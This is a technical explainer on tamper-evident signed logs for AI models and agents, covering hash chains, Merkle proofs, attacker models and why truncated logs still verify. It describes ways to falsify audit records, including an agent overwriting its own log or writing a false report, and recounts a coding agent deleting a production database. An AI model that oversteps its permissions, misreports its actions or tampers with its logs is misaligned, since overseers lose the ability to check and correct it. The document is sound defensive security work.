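# Tail truncation, split views and key theft in signed logs of AI models and agents

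## What does a signed log of AI records contain, and what does each check prove?

A signed log is a list of records, called entries. The log writer adds entries only at the end and signs the log, so that others can check later whether anyone changed it. Anyone who checks all or part of the log is a verifier. Developers and operators of AI systems keep such logs mainly to record what a model consists of and what an AI agent did. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, edit files or call other services through software that carries out its requests.

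For models, the typical entry is a digest, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The common function SHA-256 gives 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same digest, a file that differs by one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel Labs prototype that hashes every dataset and model file entering or leaving a training pipeline, and logs the digests with signed statements of what each step did. Somebody who later downloads the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can hash the file and compare the result with the logged digest. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes logging human decisions as well as fine-tuning runs,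 evaluation results, deployments and changes of prompt template. These decisions include approvals and waivers, each logged with the name of the person responsible and the reasons.

For agents, the entries describe actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each entry eight fields: the tool call the model proposed, any guardrail's verdict, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources consulted, the software versions, and, in multi-agent work, who delegated the task to whom. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between providers and versions and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, includes reasoning where available,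 along with messages, tool calls, results and system events. Including reasoning doesn't affect the log's security, because the same hashes and signatures protect whatever the entries contain. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, usually writes these entries, and it usually belongs to the company whose agent it is.

Verifiers check the log after the events it records. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant steered a customer to an unsuitable product. Months later, the compliance team needs to know which version of the model was running, with which settings, and who had approved it. They also imagine a hospital whose safety office finds a cluster of delayed follow-ups and wants the same facts about the assistant that drafted the doctors' notes. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a dispute in which one organisation's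 agent gave a task to another's, harm resulted, and the two organisations disagree about whether anyone authorised it. Regulators are verifiers too, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require the providers of some systems to build in automatic logging. Most of these verifiers were not there when the events happened, and the log writer has had plenty of time to alter the log.

### A run in eight entries

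In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In a post on X, the founder, Jeremy Crane, traced the loss to a single call to the cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A signed log is meant to help a customer or an insurer check such an account afterwards.

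Here is an invented run of the same kind.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's instruction: repair a failing data migration in the test environment |
| 2 | Tool call: read the migration script |
| 3 | Tool call: run the script on the test database (it fails) |
| 4 | Tool call: edit the script |
| 5 | The developer's approval to run the edited script on the test database |
| 6 | Tool call: run the edited script on the test database |
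| 7 | Tool call: a command that deletes the production database |
| 8 | The agent's report to the developer |

After entry 6, the log writer sent an outside auditor a checkpoint, which is a signed statement containing the log's length and one hash that covers every entry. It has sent nothing since, so the auditor holds a commitment only to entries 1 to 6. Entries 7 and 8 exist only on machines the log writer controls.

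### Signing entries, then chaining them

In the simplest design, the log writer signs each entry separately. It keeps a private key secret and hands out a public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a given text, and anyone with the public key can check one. If somebody without the private key alters the command in entry 7 or makes up an entry, the signature check fails.

Separate signatures detect nothing more than that. Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, another IETF draft, that a signed record shows that its issuer produced those bytes. It does not show when the issuer produced them relative to the records on either side, or that the verifier received every record. If someone removes entry 5 from the folder, the other seven signatures still verify. Sequence numbers inside the signed text would reveal the gap, but not a substitute entry 5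 that the log writer signed a month later under the same number.

A hash chain ties the entries together. Write e_i for the i-th entry, H for the hash function and || for joining two strings end to end. The log writer starts from a fixed value h_0 and computes

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

for each new entry. The newest value, the head of the chain, depends on every entry so far and on their order. Once the log writer has signed h_8, one signature covers the whole run. Change a character in entry 5 and h_5 comes out different, and so do h_6, h_7 and h_8. Deleting entry 5, inserting something after it or swapping it with entry 4 has the same result. A verifier who has the eight entries replays the calculation and compares the last value with the signed one.

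Many current agent logs are built roughly this way. Ojewale and colleagues' small Python library starts its chain from the fixed word "GENESIS", and its checking function returns the position of the first mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which runs on a separate machine and allows or denies an agent's tool calls, stores a sequence number, the previous hash and the row's own hash with every decision. Its checker can distinguish a missing row from an altered one.

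Anyone who can rewrite the whole table can also recompute every hash in the chain, and the log writer can then sign the new head. *aiAuthZ* states that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparison with a copy of the head stored elsewhere. Someone who kept the original h_6, a single short value, can detect any later change to entries 1 to 6. Without a saved head, a reader must trust the log writer that the chain is the original.

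The second weakness is the size of the proofs. To show that entry 2 belongs to the chain ending in h_8, the log writer has to supply h_1 and every entry from 2 to 8. That is little data for a log of eight entries, but proofs can become very large in longer logs. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that proving a randomly chosen event is present in a log of 80 million events takes 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes, compared with roughly 3 kilobytes using their alternative.

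### The Merkle tree and its two proofs

The alternative is a Merkle tree. The log writer hashes each entry to make a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, the root. For the eight entries the tree looks like this, with L7 the hash of entry 7 and N(5-8) the hash that covers entries 5 to 8:

```
                       R8
                /              \
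          N(1-4)                N(5-8)
         /      \              /      \
     N(1-2)    N(3-4)      N(5-6)    N(7-8)
     /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
    L1   L2   L3   L4     L5   L6   L7   L8
```

The details here follow *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a 2021 specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. The log puts a 0x00 byte in front of each entry before hashing it and a 0x01 byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off an inner node of the tree as an entry. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than that number. The tree for the first six entries therefore has four on the left and two on the right, and its root is R6 = H(N(1-4) || N(5-6)), where the formula omits the prefix byte. The number of entries fully determines the shape of the tree, which is why a checkpoint states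 the size next to the root. In the specification, a checkpoint also carries a timestamp and is called a signed tree head.

Suppose the log writer now issues a second checkpoint, with size 8 and root R8, and a customer wants to know whether the deletion command is under it. The customer has entry 7 and the checkpoint and nothing else. The log writer sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: L8, N(5-6) and N(1-4). The customer then

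1. hashes entry 7 to get L7;
2. hashes L7 with L8 to get N(7-8);
3. hashes N(5-6) with N(7-8) to get N(5-8);
4. hashes N(1-4) with N(5-8), and compares the result with R8.

If the two match, entry 7 is in the tree at the seventh position. To fake a match for a different command, the log writer would need two inputs with the same hash. The customer receives only hashes, not the other seven entries, which matters when an agent's tool calls contain business secrets or personal data.

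The auditor, by contrast, has a checkpoint for size 6 and no entries. No inclusion proof for entry 7 can succeed against that checkpoint, because the procedure of Laurie and colleagues first compares the entry's position with the size of the tree, and that check fails. The auditor can instead take the new checkpoint and use a consistency proof to check whether its log is the old log with entries added. From size 6 to size 8, this proof also has three hashes: N(5-6), N(7-8) and N(1-4).

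The auditor first hashes N(1-4) with N(5-6). The result must equal R6, the root already on file. Next the auditor hashes N(5-6) with N(7-8) to get N(5-8), then hashes N(1-4) with N(5-8) to get a root that must equal R8. Both calculations use N(1-4) and N(5-6), so the first six entries of the new log must be the six that the old checkpoint covered. If the log writer had replaced the approval in entry 5 after sending out the first checkpoint, N(5-6) would have changed and no three hashes would give both roots, so the auditor can detect the change without reading entry 5.

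Both proofs grow slowly because doubling the log adds one level to the tree. An inclusion proof in a log of n entries needs at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up, and a consistency proof needs at most one more. For a million entries, the limits are 20 and 21 hashes, or 640 and 672 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A chain of the same length would need half a million hashes, on average, to prove that one entry is present.

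Several agent logs combine hash chains with Merkle trees. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain every event, then build a separate small tree over each batch and hash each batch root together with the previous one. *Mandato* (2026), a system of signed permissions for agents, also chains its records and periodically computes Merkle roots over batches of them. Inclusion proofs stay short, but checking that a late batch descends from an early one requires all the batch roots in between. With 100 events per batch, a million events produce 10,000 roots, or 320 kilobytes, whereas a single growing tree needs 672 bytes for the same check. The larger size is still tolerable for most purposes. The overhead of logging is also low. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event for their full system, and a typical tool call takes much longer than that.

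### Where the design comes from

Merkle trees and inclusion proofs were already well known when Crosby and Wallach wrote their paper. They contributed the consistency proof, and called the structure that supports it a history tree. Earlier work on authenticated data had mostly assumed an honest author and unreliable storage, but Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log writer itself might cheat. It could sign one root today and an unrelated root tomorrow, each valid on its own, so they required it to prove, on demand, that any two roots are consistent about past entries. They also warned that someone has to request these proofs, because a log writer that knows nobody will audit a given commitment can tamper with the entries under it at no risk.

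Certificate Transparency uses nearly the same tree on the web, with a small change in how it handles trees that are not full. A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Browsers trust hundreds of them, and any one can issue a false certificate by mistake or on purpose. The authority therefore submits each certificate to a public log and gets back a signed promise to include it, typically within 24 hours. Browsers reject certificates that arrive without such promises. Monitors, who may be the website owners or firms they hire, search the logs for certificates that nobody ordered, which is how rogue certificates from the authority Symantec were found. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found that no browser with public documentation on the point checks inclusion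 proofs itself, for privacy and speed, so much of the checking falls to the monitors and to a separate audit service that Google runs for Chrome.

AI logs differ from the web's certificate logs in two ways. First, certificates are public, but an agent's tool calls are mostly private, and an agent can make thousands of them a day. Mih's design therefore leaves the entries with their producer and sends out only the checkpoints. Second, a browser can reject an unlogged certificate, but a database will ordinarily execute a command even if nobody logged it.

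### Integrity, order, time, completeness and truth

When a verifier's software reports that a log is valid, it has established only some of five separate claims. One is integrity, the claim that the entries are the same bytes the log writer committed to earlier. Hashes and signatures support this claim directly, as far back as the oldest checkpoint the verifier has reason to trust.

Order is the claim that entry 5 came before entry 7. The chain and the tree both fix each entry's position, but that position reflects the order of recording, which can differ from the order of events. Agents often run several tools at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues record simultaneous calls in a single sequence and tag the entries so that a verifier does not mistake the sequence for cause and effect. In Certificate Transparency, the leaves need not be in strict chronological order.

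A timestamp is even weaker evidence if the log writer supplies it. A timestamp of 14:02 on entry 5 is, by itself, only the log writer's statement about its own clock. But if the auditor received the first checkpoint at 14:10, the approval in entry 5 existed by then, and nobody can have invented it the next morning to cover for the deletion. Entry 7 has no such outside limit yet.

Completeness is the claim that every relevant event is in the log, but some designers use the word in a narrower sense. In Mih's draft, a range of entries is complete if the verifier received everything the log writer committed between two positions, which a tree can prove. *Mandato* offers auditors a check of "completeness and integrity" without trust in the operator, but that check can hold only in the narrower sense. If the harness had never recorded the deletion, the remaining entries would still form a flawless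 log with short proofs and a valid signature, because an omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor their checkpoint, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows formally. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder is not meant to ensure completeness.

Finally, truth concerns whether an entry's statements are correct. An inclusion proof for entry 8 shows that the log writer recorded this report, but not that the report correctly describes what happened to the production database. Checking that requires other evidence, such as the cloud provider's own record of the commands it received.

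## Who could tamper with such a log, and with what powers?

After a run that ended with a deleted production database, several people might have a motive to alter the log. The developer might want the approval in entry 5 to look narrower, and the operator might want entry 7 removed. Any intruder who caused the deletion would want it to look like the agent's mistake. One of these people may hold the signing key and another only the password to a backup, so a check that detects tampering by one can miss tampering by the other.

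### Eight ways to falsify the run

| Attack | Definition | In the eight-entry run |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Changing an existing entry and leaving it in place | Entry 5 becomes an approval for any database |
| Interior deletion | Removing an entry while keeping at least one later entry | Entry 5 disappears and entries 6 to 8 stay |
| Reordering | Keeping the entries but changing their sequence | Entries 5 and 6 swap places, so the script seems to run before the approval |
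| Tail truncation | Removing the latest entries and presenting the rest as the whole log | Entries 7 and 8 disappear |
| Split view, or equivocation | Signing two histories, neither of which continues the other, and showing them to different parties | A customer sees the deletion at position 7, an insurer sees a harmless query there |
| Backdating | Giving an entry an earlier time or position than its real one | The developer approves the deletion the next morning, and the log writer dates the approval to the day before |
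| Omission | Never writing an entry for an event that happened | The harness passes on the deletion command without recording it |
| Fabrication | Writing an entry for an event that did not happen | The harness records an approval that the developer never gave |

Truncation and omission can leave identical files that contain only entries 1 to 6. Somebody outside may hold a checkpoint that covers entry 7 if it was truncated, but not if it was omitted, because an omitted entry was never in the log.

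A split view requires two conflicting histories. If the customer's checkpoint covers eight entries and the insurer's covers the first six of the same eight, a consistency proof connects them, and the insurer just has a shortened log. If the log writer signs a different entry 7 for the insurer, no such proof exists. Crosby and Wallach describe how a dishonest log writer can create this conflict by rolling the log back, adding new entries on a new branch and abandoning the old one. If nobody outside saw the old branch, only one history survives, and the attack amounts to a truncation followed by a fabrication.

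Researchers use some of these words differently. Bindschaedler and colleagues count truncation as a form of deletion. *Hearsay*, a benchmark of agent records (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses "omission" both when the harness never wrote something and when somebody removed it from the finished record. A detection rate for "deletion" or "omission" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these attacks the researchers carried out.

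### Six attackers

The weakest attacker can change the stored log but has no key. This outsider can read the entries unless the log writer encrypts them, and reading them may be the attacker's only aim. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete agent log a high-value target because it may contain the full task, the model's reasoning and personal data. The outsider can also destroy the log or replace it with last week's version, which still has a valid signature. The outsider can't edit a signed entry unnoticed, but can rewrite an unsigned hash chain. Instead of signatures, some older designs use secret keys that the log writer shares with the verifier. Anyone who can check an entry with such a key can also forge one, so Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), count a malicious verifier as an insider.

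An intruder who takes over the logging machine gets everything on it, usually including the signing key. If the key is in a separate hardware module, the intruder can't copy it but can often use the module to sign. According to Ma and Tsudik, experienced attackers often target the logging system first, to hide the details of the attack or to frame innocent users, and the entries from just before the break-in are the natural ones to delete. The intruder can also withhold any checkpoint the machine has not yet sent, but can't reach copies that have already left the machine.

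The operator has all these powers from the first entry onwards, without breaking into anything. According to Hood's *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026), an internet draft for logging the identities of agents, a compromised log operator could sign and log a false identity document, refuse to log valid statements, backdate statements by changing its clock before signing, or run two logs in parallel for different verifiers. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that an operator who delays sending a checkpoint until a run has finished can first see whether the run contains anything embarrassing. In the slides for their talk, Crosby and Wallach also name the malicious administrator, an employee with enough access to do most of this alone.

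The agent may be able to write to its own log. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) observes that an operating system's kernel writes the audit trail, but an agent's transcript sits in files that its own tools can modify. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says most agents keep a simple log file without the usual protections, such as an append-only setting, so a malicious skill or tool can overwrite it. If the agent's tools run under the same user account as the harness, and that account can read the key, the agent has the intruder's powers. If the log is on another machine, the agent can't change or delete stored entries, but it can still write a false report like entry 8.

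This matters even if the model isn't scheming, because an agent can come under someone else's control through prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains text that the model takes for an instruction. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that the code that misbehaves, whether because of an injection or a bug, is also the code that writes the trace. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the US standards agency NIST wants logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves. Hood meets that demand by having the platform that issues an agent's identity sign every entry, and argues that the agent can then neither forge nor omit one. The argument holds for the events in that log, because the platform itself activates, suspends and revokes agents. It doesn't hold for tool calls, which start with the agent and reach a log on another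 machine only if they pass through a component that reports them.

A network attacker cannot sign checkpoints, but it can block and delay the messages a verifier receives. If the verifier fetches checkpoints through a proxy or cache that the attacker controls, the attacker can also replay an old one. A customer who asks for the latest checkpoint and receives the six-entry one sees a valid signature and cannot tell that the log has grown. Blocked messages are hard to recognise as an attack because ordinary faults look the same. Laurie and colleagues explain that Certificate Transparency clients carry on while checks are outstanding because connections fail and firewalls interfere. A network attacker is most useful to a dishonest operator, who needs to keep the recipients of two different histories from comparing them.

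The last attacker is a dishonest witness. A witness is a party independent of the log writer that compares each checkpoint with the last one it accepted, then signs or keeps it. A witness that colludes with the operator can sign both branches of a split view or discard the one checkpoint that would expose a truncation. It can't alter entries or sign as the log writer. Hood treats a colluding set of witnesses as no better than a colluding operator, so a verifier has to assume that some of them are honest. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor. In Figuera's design, the services that an agent calls sign receipts for the calls, and at least one service must be honest. If all of them collude with the operator, the receipts can't expose what they invent together. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, also don't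 solve the case of an operator who colludes across all the roles. Even if the witness is a separate company, an operator who hosts its machine may be able to use its key.

| Attacker | Can read | Can write | Can sign | Can delay or withhold | Possible aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with access to storage | Stored entries, unless encrypted | Stored copies | Nothing | The stored log, by deleting it or restoring an old version | Steal secrets, destroy evidence |
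| Intruder on the host from t_c | Everything on the host | Everything on the host, including new entries | Anything, as the log writer | Checkpoints not yet sent | Hide the break-in, frame someone |
| Operator | Everything | Everything from entry 1 | Anything, as the log writer | Entries, checkpoints and answers to verifiers | Avoid liability |
| Agent with access to its log | Whatever its tools can open | Its own reports, and log files within reach of its tools | Anything if it can reach the key, otherwise nothing | New entries, if it can stall the harness | Hide a broken rule, carry out an injected instruction |
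| Network attacker | Unencrypted traffic | Nothing in the log | Nothing | Messages to and from the verifier | Keep a verifier on an old or separate history |
| Dishonest witness | Checkpoints, sometimes entries | Nothing in the log | Only its own countersignature | Countersignatures and warnings | Help the operator |

A real attacker may have the powers listed in several rows. Figuera's adversary, for example, controls the agent, the operator's machines and the network path at once, and lacks only the keys held by the services and the agent's owner.

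### Before and after the takeover

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers devices that an attacker might capture and that only occasionally contact a trusted computer, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank. Once attackers take over a machine at t_c, they control what it writes, so no security measure can protect later entries. Earlier entries can be protected if the machine left behind something that the attacker cannot reproduce, such as a checkpoint on another computer or an authentication code made with a key erased before the takeover.

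Suppose the intruder arrives just after entry 8, and the auditor already holds a checkpoint covering entries 1 to 6. The intruder can delete those entries from the machine but cannot replace them with others that match the checkpoint. Entries 7 and 8 are also honest, but nobody outside the machine holds a commitment to them. If the machine uses an ordinary signing key, the intruder can drop or replace them. Entries from 9 onwards may be false from the start, and more frequent checkpoints don't help with these, because a checkpoint over a false entry only proves that the entry existed by then. The protected part of the log therefore ends at the last checkpoint to leave the machine before the intruder arrives at t_c, unless the machine also protects its newest entries locally with keys that it keeps replacing.

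Schneier and Kelsey say that the machine should send its entries more often when the danger of a takeover is greater. If one expects a takeover every minute, it should send them at least once or twice a minute. They also note that an intruder who arrives while the machine is still writing an entry, before it has replaced the key for that entry, can alter or delete that entry as well. Cryptography can't prevent deletion, they add, but can reveal it afterwards, provided that the machine eventually contacts the trusted computer.

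A verifier usually doesn't know t_c. The intruder can keep writing ordinary-looking entries for weeks, so an investigator has to date the break-in from other evidence and distrust everything after the earliest plausible moment. A prompt injection may be easier to date. If an agent can write to its own log, the takeover happens when the model reads the malicious text, so a harness that records each document before passing it to the model logs that text before the takeover. In the example, if the migration script had contained the instruction to delete the database, the contents logged with entry 2 would show it. Those contents would be safe from the agent only if a copy or checkpoint had left the machine before the agent's next action.

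### When the log writer is the suspect

Schneier and Kelsey called the logging machine untrusted, but they did not generally expect anyone to compromise it. Ma and Tsudik also assume that it behaves honestly unless an attacker controls it. Crosby and Wallach call this threat model forward integrity. It assumes the machine is honest at first, and the cryptography protects what was logged during that time.

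An operator who sets out to deceive controls the machine before entry 1, so there is no honest period and the guarantee covers no entries. Schneier and Kelsey hoped to cover a related case, a computer in the hands of a marginally trusted person who might later want to "rewrite history". But their scheme requires the machine to destroy each key after use, and a person who controls its software from the beginning can keep the keys. Against such an operator, the only useful commitments are those that other people hold. These commitments stop the operator from changing its account later, though they don't make the entries true.

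Disputes about AI systems often take this form because the audited party keeps the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes developers responsible for building an agent's logging and deployers responsible for configuring it, including its protection against tampering. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness writes the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* accordingly treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party. In the mortgage dispute that Ojewale and colleagues imagine, the main evidence would be a log that the bank wrote, signed and stored.

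The older threat model is adequate when the operator is not an adversary. For example, a compliance team that wants to know why its own assistant failed needs protection only from intruders and the agent. In other cases it's unclear who the operator is. If a company runs a vendor's coding agent on its own laptops, the company controls the log files and the vendor controls the software that writes them, so each has reason to suspect the other after an accident.

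Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the log writer is honest, but they still assumed that separate clients create the events, send them to the log writer, receive a commitment in return and immediately pass it to auditors. They trust a client only while it is inserting an event, since a client that later colludes with the log writer can no longer take the event back. A typical agent has no such client, because its harness both creates and stores each entry. Kuehlewind and Birkholz call the resulting threat recorder collusion, and recommend using an independent recorder or registering the records with an outside log. Without either, nobody outside the operator's control receives a commitment when the harness writes entry 7.

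## Why does a log with its end cut off still pass verification?

An operator who wants to hide the database deletion in the eight-entry run can remove entries 7 and 8 and hand over the rest. Whether a verifier detects this depends on what it checks. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), another internet draft, specifies the checks for a format in which every entry has its own signature and contains the hash of the previous entry. For each line of the file, the verifier confirms that the required fields are there, rebuilds the signed bytes and checks the signature. Then it compares the stored hash with the hash of the previous line, and the public key with the one it expects from this signer.

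Here are the results for two shortened versions of the run.

| Check | Entries 7 and 8 removed | Entry 4 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is a complete entry | 6 of 6 pass | 7 of 7 pass |
| Every signature fits its line | 6 of 6 pass | 7 of 7 pass |
| The first line has no link to a predecessor | Passes | Passes |
| Every later line contains the hash of the line before it | 5 of 5 pass | 5 of 6 pass, entry 5 fails |
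| The public key belongs to the expected signer | Passes | Passes |

After the cut, the verifier has six signatures and five links to check, all of which were also valid in the full log. Entry 6 contains a hash of entry 5 but nothing about entry 7, which did not exist when the signer wrote entry 6. Sequence numbers don't help either, because the numbers 1 to 6 have no gap. The checker in *aiAuthZ* looks for sequence gaps, wrong predecessor hashes and wrong row hashes, and a cut at the end produces none of them.

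If entry 4 is removed, the link breaks because entry 5 still contains entry 4's hash, but the line before it is now entry 3. An attacker could repair the link by writing entry 3's hash into entry 5. However, the signature covers that field, so the attacker would need the signing key and would also have to re-sign entries 6, 7 and 8. Removing entry 1 fails too, because the first line in Sahu's format must not link to a predecessor, and entry 2 does. The format does not mark which entry is the last.

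### The prefix argument

The same reasoning applies to any verifier that accepts a log of entries x_1, ..., x_n if x_1 passes some test A and every later entry x_i passes some test B together with x_(i-1). Test B can include signatures, hashes, sequence numbers and a rule that timestamps never run backwards. For the first k entries alone, the verifier runs A on x_1 and B on the pairs up to (x_(k-1), x_k), and the full log has already passed all these tests. So if the verifier accepts all n entries, it also accepts the first k, for every k from 1 to n. Anyone can therefore shorten the eight-entry log to seven different lengths that still pass, without any key.

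Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) note in *BioFirewall* that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log looks like a complete but shorter one. They are describing the log of their own system, which screens plans for editing genomes before an AI agent carries them out.

The gap also appears in security proofs. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's memory with a chain of keyed hashes, which only the holder of a secret key can compute. To prove that nobody else can alter the chain unnoticed, the paper takes the first position where the presented log differs from the honest one and shows that the attacker must have forged a keyed hash there. A truncated log has no such position, because the remaining entries are unchanged. The proof therefore needs a separate step for truncation, which relies on a checkpoint that contains the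 log's length.

A better test on the file would not solve the problem by itself, because the log once had six entries and the verifier would have been right to accept it then. A verifier that uses only the file and a fixed public key must give the same answer whenever it receives the same bytes. One defence is for the log writer to mark the end of the log with a value that it replaces with every new entry, chosen so that nobody can work out earlier values from the longer log. Aggregate tags, which combine the authentication codes of all entries into one, do this. They don't stop an attacker who copied the whole file, including the tag, when it had six entries.

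The other kind of defence gives the verifier outside knowledge of how long the log was. Ali and colleagues' verifier can take an entry count and a head hash that someone has kept elsewhere. With the count alone, it would detect a plain cut but not an attacker's replacement of entries 7 and 8 with two harmless ones, so it needs the hash too. Sahu describes the minimum as a signed statement of the log's identity, length and head hash. The draft doesn't require one, because some of the systems it is meant for have no connection to an outside party that could hold the statement.

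A verifier may also have outside knowledge of a single entry. In *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023), a device that interacts with another can get a receipt from a trusted notary proving that the other device logged the interaction. If the cloud provider held such a receipt for entry 7, it would know that the six-entry log was incomplete, even though the log passed verification.

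### Variants of the cut

An attacker needs only write access to the stored file to make a plain cut, at least where every entry has its own signature. Other variants require more than write access, but they get past some defences that would stop a plain cut.

An attacker can cut the end off a log and let it grow again. Suppose an attacker removes entries 7 and 8 while the harness is still running, and the harness computes each new link from the last line in the file. The harness will then write a new entry 7 with a correct link to entry 6 and a genuine signature, even though the attacker doesn't have the key. After a few more tasks, the cut is in the middle of the file, so a reader has no reason to suspect that entries are missing. If the harness instead keeps the last hash in memory, its next entry will contain the hash of the deleted entry 8, and verification will fail. An attacker who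 has the key can avoid this by writing the new entries directly.

Journald, the default logging system on almost all modern Linux distributions, had a flaw of this kind for more than ten years. Its optional sealing feature authenticates the log with a key that it replaces every 15 minutes by default, so that an intruder cannot forge older entries. Dörre and Ottenhues showed in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* that an intruder could still remove sealed entries from the end, resume logging and pass verification. Journald wrote no seal for a period without entries, so a period whose entries had been removed looked the same as one that never had any.

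The flaw dated from 2012, when sealing was new. The developers merged a fix in November 2023 and released it the next month in version 255 of systemd, the software suite that includes journald. Even with the fix, if journald stopped during the last full period before the break-in, the intruder can still remove whatever journald logged after the stop. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, the vendor reportedly denied that the finding was a security vulnerability. The entry still lists the flaw as disputed.

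Replaying an old checkpoint works against logs that have one signature over the whole tree instead of one per entry. Removing entries 7 and 8 changes the root from R8 to R6, so the signature on R8 no longer verifies. But the log writer signed a checkpoint for R6 earlier in the run, and that signature is still valid. An outsider with a copy of that checkpoint can present it with the six remaining entries, and the shortened log passes verification. It also matches the auditor's records, because the auditor received only that checkpoint. The operator doesn't need the old copy, since it can sign R6 again with today's date.

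Whoever controls the host can also roll back the entire machine by restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of it. If they take the snapshot after entry 6 and restore it after entry 8, the log returns to six entries. The key, the sequence counter, the harness's memory and any tag that marks the end of the log also return to their earlier state, so everything on the machine is consistent. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for virtual machines that run in protected memory, keeps trusted counter values along with each log's entry count and uses them to check that the log is up to date. Such a counter helps only if restoring the snapshot leaves it unchanged. Restoring a snapshot after a disk failure produces the same mismatch between counter and log as an attack, so the counter can show that entries are missing but not why.

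An attacker can also make the cut look like a crash by deleting the last entries and then crashing the machine. Computers hold new data in temporary memory before writing it to disk, and a crash destroys whatever is still there. A verifier that treated every such loss as tampering would reject the logs of honest machines after each power cut. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) calculates how much loss a verifier has to tolerate. If temporary memory can hold c entries and the last entry on disk is number n, the unreliable range runs from n - c + 1 to n + c. For c = 2 and a log that ends at entry 6, this is 5 to 8. Entries 7 and 8 are in the range, so even a verifier who knows that the run had eight entries can't prove that anyone deleted them.

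### Stopped early or trimmed?

Dörre and Ottenhues remark that the end of a log is usually the most important part after a breach. The same is true after an agent causes an accident, because serious harm tends to end the run. A developer who sees the production database disappear will stop the agent, so the destructive call and the agent's report on it are among the last entries the harness writes. In the example, the cut removes two of the eight entries, including all the evidence of the deletion. The remaining six describe a failed migration script, an edit, an approval and a second run on the test database.

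The end of a log is also the easiest part to remove without leaving an obvious gap in the events it records. If only entry 7 were removed, the link to entry 8 would break, and entry 8 might still mention a deletion that no other entry records. If the end is removed, the remaining entries can't describe the missing events because the harness wrote those entries before the events happened, although they may mention plans.

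A missing end is hard to spot because agent runs have no predictable length. An agent may need six steps or six hundred, and a run may end early because the agent reaches its spending limit, the developer closes the laptop, or the process crashes. A log of entries 1 to 6 is consistent with any of these, and running the edited script is a natural last step. Ma and Tsudik point out that a trusted server could predict the number of the last entry if the machine wrote entries at a fixed rate. They thought this impractical for most systems, because events arrive unevenly and a fixed rate would keep the machine from making full use of its computing power and storage.

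A closing entry removes part of the ambiguity. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine ends each log with a special final record and erases its key. If every agent run had to end this way, a log without the final record would be visibly unfinished. But a run that crashed has no final record either, so a missing record could mean a crash or a deletion. The record also can't protect a log that is still open, such as the log of a run in progress. And an operator who has kept the key can write a false closing entry right after entry 6.

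### The accountability-block test

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, September 2026) reports a tampering test that missed truncation entirely. The paper deals with agents that a safety system has halted and cannot restart on its own authority. A named person then decides what happens. The decision, the system's evidence and the person's signature go into an "accountability proof block". Fernandez stores these blocks in a log where each entry has a keyed hash over its sequence number, its content and the previous entry's keyed hash.

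Fernandez made logs of ten entries and tampered with them in five ways, 100 times each:

- changing a value in a middle entry
- removing the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing a keyed hash with random characters
- forging the first entry and adjusting the link in the second to match

The verifier detected all 500 attempts, but none of them removed entries from the end of the log. Removing the middle entry breaks the link in the entry after it, just as removing entry 4 does in the eight-entry run. If Fernandez had removed the last of the ten entries, the other nine would have passed every check the paper describes for the chain. The test therefore provides no evidence about truncation, although the paper states that "any deletion or reordering of entries breaks the chain".

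The hundred trials confirm little more than that the program behaves consistently. Removing a middle entry always breaks the link, because the keyed hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. One trial that removed the tenth entry would have been more informative than the other 99 deletions.

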